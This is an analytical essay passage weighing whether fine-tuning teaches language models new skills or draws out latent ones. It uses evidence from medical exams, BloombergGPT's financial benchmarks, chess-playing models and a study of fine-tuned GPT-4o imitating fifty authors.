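The best-known comparison in medicine, from 2023, is between models from different companies. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without changing its parameters (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*).

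GPT-4 scored about 82% with a plain prompt. To raise this score, the Microsoft team's system looked up similar questions in the exam's training set and put them in the prompt, along with reasoning GPT-4 had written for them. It then shuffled the options several times and took a vote among the answers.

The two base models were different, so the comparison doesn't show that Google's fine-tuning was useless. GPT-4 also used specialised data, because its prompts could draw on thousands of the exam's training questions. But the prompting method raised GPT-4's score by about 8 points, twice the gap between the two final scores, so with plain prompts it would have scored below Google's fine-tuned model.

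*Baichuan-M1* (2025), which describes a Chinese medical model, also reports problems with further training a finished model on medical text. In preliminary experiments, the developers found it hard to improve medical ability this way without harming general ability. They think post-training, or training a new model from scratch, works better.

### Facts, vocabulary and reasoning

A higher score in a field can come from new facts, familiarity with the field's vocabulary, a better answer format or better reasoning, and the evidence differs for each.

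Fine-tuning can teach a model facts, as it did with Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's medical codes, but the model mostly learns only the facts in its training examples. If a model needs to know private facts, that is therefore a good reason to fine-tune it, provided that the examples include those facts.

The evidence on vocabulary is less encouraging. Two of Jeong's tests asked what an abbreviation meant in a particular patient's notes, which seems like something medical text should teach. On one of these tests, only three of the ten medical models improved their average accuracy across abbreviations when given no worked examples, and none improved when given three.

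None of these tests isolates reasoning. Choosing a drug for a pregnant patient with kidney disease requires knowing the drugs' effects and weighing them against each other, and a wrong answer could come from a failure at either. A better test would give both models the relevant facts in the prompt. If the medical model still scored higher, better reasoning would be the more likely explanation.

### Finance

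Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it described in 2023, from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat open general models of the time on most financial tests. But Bloomberg didn't train a comparable model on general text alone, so the effect of the financial text is uncertain.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4.

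| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |
| Judging the sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 |

GPT-4 led on three of the four tasks, by more than 30 points on two of them. On the fourth, an older general model with 20 billion parameters did as well as BloombergGPT, so financial text probably doesn't explain BloombergGPT's lead over GPT-4. A small conventional program trained on labelled agreements of the same kind scored 83, far above all of these models, so examples labelled for the exact task helped more than hundreds of billions of tokens of general financial text.

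GPT-4 was probably a much larger model, and these scores are now three years old, so they can't show whether a specialised model still leads anywhere in 2026. A bank might still expect fine-tuning to help with its own categories or the facts in its private files, which a general model has had no chance to learn, but it has less reason to expect better financial reasoning.

### Chess as hidden ability

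People record chess games as text lists of moves, so a model trained on these records can play by continuing one. The researcher Nicholas Carlini tried this with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting. His prompt was the start of a game record, with a heading that listed the players as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. The model played very well over a few dozen games, even in positions that had never occurred online.

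Chess ratings use the same formula as Chatbot Arena's scores, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5, the level of a good club player.

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight, in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, tested 13 language models against the chess program Stockfish at its easiest setting. According to Willison (2024), most were terrible and the exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which did far better than newer chat models, including GPT-4o.

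Two changes to the prompt brought GPT-4o almost up to the older model's level. Dynomight gave it three examples of a position and a legal reply, and had it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. Three examples are too few to teach chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability. Repeating the moves probably helped because it made the conversation resemble a game record, the form in which the model had learned chess. Willison points out that, according to OpenAI, GPT-4's training text included game records, all from players rated 1800 or higher.

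Fine-tuning doesn't always undo the effect of a bad prompt format. The chat version of GPT-3.5 made illegal chess moves in roughly 5% to 25% of positions, depending on the prompt, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so in about 0.1% to 0.25%. Fine-tuning the chat version on good moves removed most of the variation between prompts that presented the game as a single block of notation. But the fine-tuned model still made more illegal moves when the players' moves appeared as alternating chat messages. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only in this second format would have underestimated it.

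Chess is therefore a good example of an ability that the chat format hides, but this doesn't show that chat training generally destroys chess skill. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had itself been trained to follow instructions. Dynomight found a much smaller gap between base and chat models in other companies' model families. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), a Qwen model trained to follow instructions did better than its base model, both before and after reinforcement learning on chess. The simplest explanation is that many of these models had learned very little chess, so the format had little skill to hide.

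### Chess as a new skill

Training on enough games teaches a weak model to play chess. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024), a language model with 125 million parameters learned to propose legal moves almost perfectly after fine-tuning on a million examples. Its performance improved with each tenfold increase in examples. If the model had already known the rules, a few examples should have been enough. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model that reached a rating of 1788 when allowed ten samples per move, and the chess-trained Llama model in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reached about 2630.

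Models can learn such skills very narrowly. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* also tested another researcher's small chess model, which played at a rating of about 2000 as White but lost every game as Black.

The strongest recent example is Queen, a model that plays chess and explains its moves. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes seven rounds of training, in which Queen learned from the results of a search for good moves. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, although it fell by about 100 points in one round. Queen finished more than 450 points above Google's Gemini, which implies that it would score about 95% in games against Gemini.

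The chess fine-tuning mostly taught the model new capability. The search supplied information about good moves that the model couldn't reliably produce itself, and the gains continued round after round. Some of the improvement may still come from using existing knowledge more dependably, because the model started at the level of a club player.

General models have improved as well. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the models tested, OpenAI's o3, beat the average chess.com player, who is rated about 611. Less than a year later, Gemini was rated up to about 2250 in the Queen results. The two tests used different rating scales and ways of playing, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is much too large to come from the scales alone.

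### Imitating fifty authors

Literature is the field where fine-tuning seems to have made the biggest difference to readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and human writers imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The 28 human writers came from leading American creative writing programmes, and nearly all were current or former Master of Fine Arts students. They earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and had no time limit.

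Three people wrote a passage for each author, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the competing passages. The people and the models received the same instructions, which contained 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate without seeing it.

The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They divided the books into extracts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the copy to write the extract from its summary. They left the test passage out of the training data.

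Readers saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original and chose which passage was the closer imitation. The 28 writers judged one another's work but never their own, and 516 college-educated people recruited online made the same comparisons. The table gives the share of choices that favoured the AI passage.

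| AI writer | Experts, style | Experts, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, prompted | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| GPT-4o alone, prompted | 32% | 19% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, the experts chose GPT-4o's passage as the better written one time in five. After fine-tuning, they chose it more than half the time, an increase of 38 percentage points. General readers already preferred the quality of GPT-4o's prose before fine-tuning, so the share who chose it rose by only 8 points.

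The paper reports these results as odds ratios, such as 8.16 for the experts' judgement of style. Experts chose the fine-tuned passage 74% of the time, so the odds were 2.86 to 1 rather than 8 to 1. The reported figure is higher because the calculation enters each choice twice, once for the winner and once for the loser, which squares the odds (2.86² is about 8.2).

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports larger margins for the same experiment, with experts preferring human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. Scoring each pair by the majority verdict of its three expert judges would produce figures of about that size.

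Chakrabarty and Dhillon also examined the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A passage full of stock phrases can be very easy to follow, which may explain why the two groups disagreed about the prompted models.

The fine-tuned models produced only one passage for each author, so the bottom row of the table depends on 30 passages. The published margins of error account for the same reader judging several pairs, but not for many readers judging the same passage, so they are probably too narrow. The experts' 58% for quality is the least secure figure. The task was also to imitate another writer from a summary, which is different from writing an original story, let alone a novel.

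### Had GPT-4o already learned the styles?

Several findings suggest that GPT-4o could already write well and that fine-tuning mainly removed its habits as an assistant. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés partly explained why experts disliked the more detectable passages among the prompted ones, but not among the fine-tuned ones. GPT-4o's original training data probably included work by many of these authors, or at least a great deal about them.

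The training sets ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 million tokens, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found no detectable link between size and readers' preferences. This also seems to suggest that fine-tuning did not teach each style from scratch, because more books should then have helped.

That argument is weaker than it looks. Each extra million tokens raised the preference for AI on quality by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +2.3. Over 10 million tokens, that interval allows anything from a 17-point loss to a 23-point gain. The token counts also measure the size of the collections only roughly, because they match the training costs and so probably include every pass through the books. The team made one pass through the books of four authors with large collections and three passes through the other authors' books, so counting every pass would make the collections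 look more alike in size than they were.

More importantly, even the smallest collection, two books, probably provided a few hundred extracts. A model might need fewer than that to learn a style, in which case more text would make little difference for any author in the study. A better test would fine-tune on 10, 100 and 1,000 extracts from the same author. Training only a hundred or so parameters, as in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, would also limit how much the model could learn.

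Fine-tuning probably taught GPT-4o some details of individual authors' styles. The model trained on Junot Díaz mixed Spanish and English as he does, and one of its sentences, about a curse that works slowly, closely resembles a sentence in his novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*. GPT-4o may have seen that novel before, but fine-tuning at least made such phrases much more likely to appear. Tony Tulathimutte, the author with the smallest collection, was the hardest to imitate. Readers preferred the AI version of his style only 18% of the time. A shortage of examples could explain this, but one author is very little evidence.

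Editing and screening may also have helped the fine-tuned models' passages. The team had an ordinary copy of GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrases and lapses of logic, and they replaced passages that copied the original or left out required content. The paper describes neither step for the prompted passages. Editing is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because experts had objected mainly to the prompted models' clichés and overwritten prose, not to their grammar.

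One control would be to fine-tune GPT-4o on one author's books and have it imitate another author. If experts liked the quality as much as when the two authors matched, the benefit would come from dropping the assistant's usual voice. If they liked it only when the authors matched, the model would have learned something specific to that author. Until someone runs that test, elicitation is the better explanation for the improvement in quality, and a mixture of elicitation and teaching is the better explanation for the closeness of the style.

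Fine-tuning changes style more easily than anything else, as seen in the models that imitated ChatGPT. But style is a large part of what readers want from literature, so changing it there can be a real improvement.

The table brings the four fields together.

| Field | Gain over a well-prompted base model | Data used | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Usually none with prompting; 1.6 points on medical knowledge when both models were fine-tuned on the task | Large collections of research articles, sometimes with questions and answers | The base models already had most of the knowledge; the small gain is probably teaching |
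| Finance | Unknown, because BloombergGPT had no matching general model; GPT-4 beat it on three tasks of four | 363 billion tokens of financial text | Undecided |
| Chess, OpenAI's models | Prompting alone brought GPT-4o close to the best text-continuing model | Three examples, plus repeating the moves | Elicitation |
| Chess, specially trained models | 915 rating points for Queen, measured from its first version rather than from a well-prompted base model | Seven rounds of training on search results; a million examples for a small model to learn legal moves | Mostly teaching |
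| Literature | Experts' choices for GPT-4o rose from 19% to 58% on quality and from 32% to 74% on style | 0.9 to 10.9 million training tokens per author | Probably elicitation for quality; a mixture for style |
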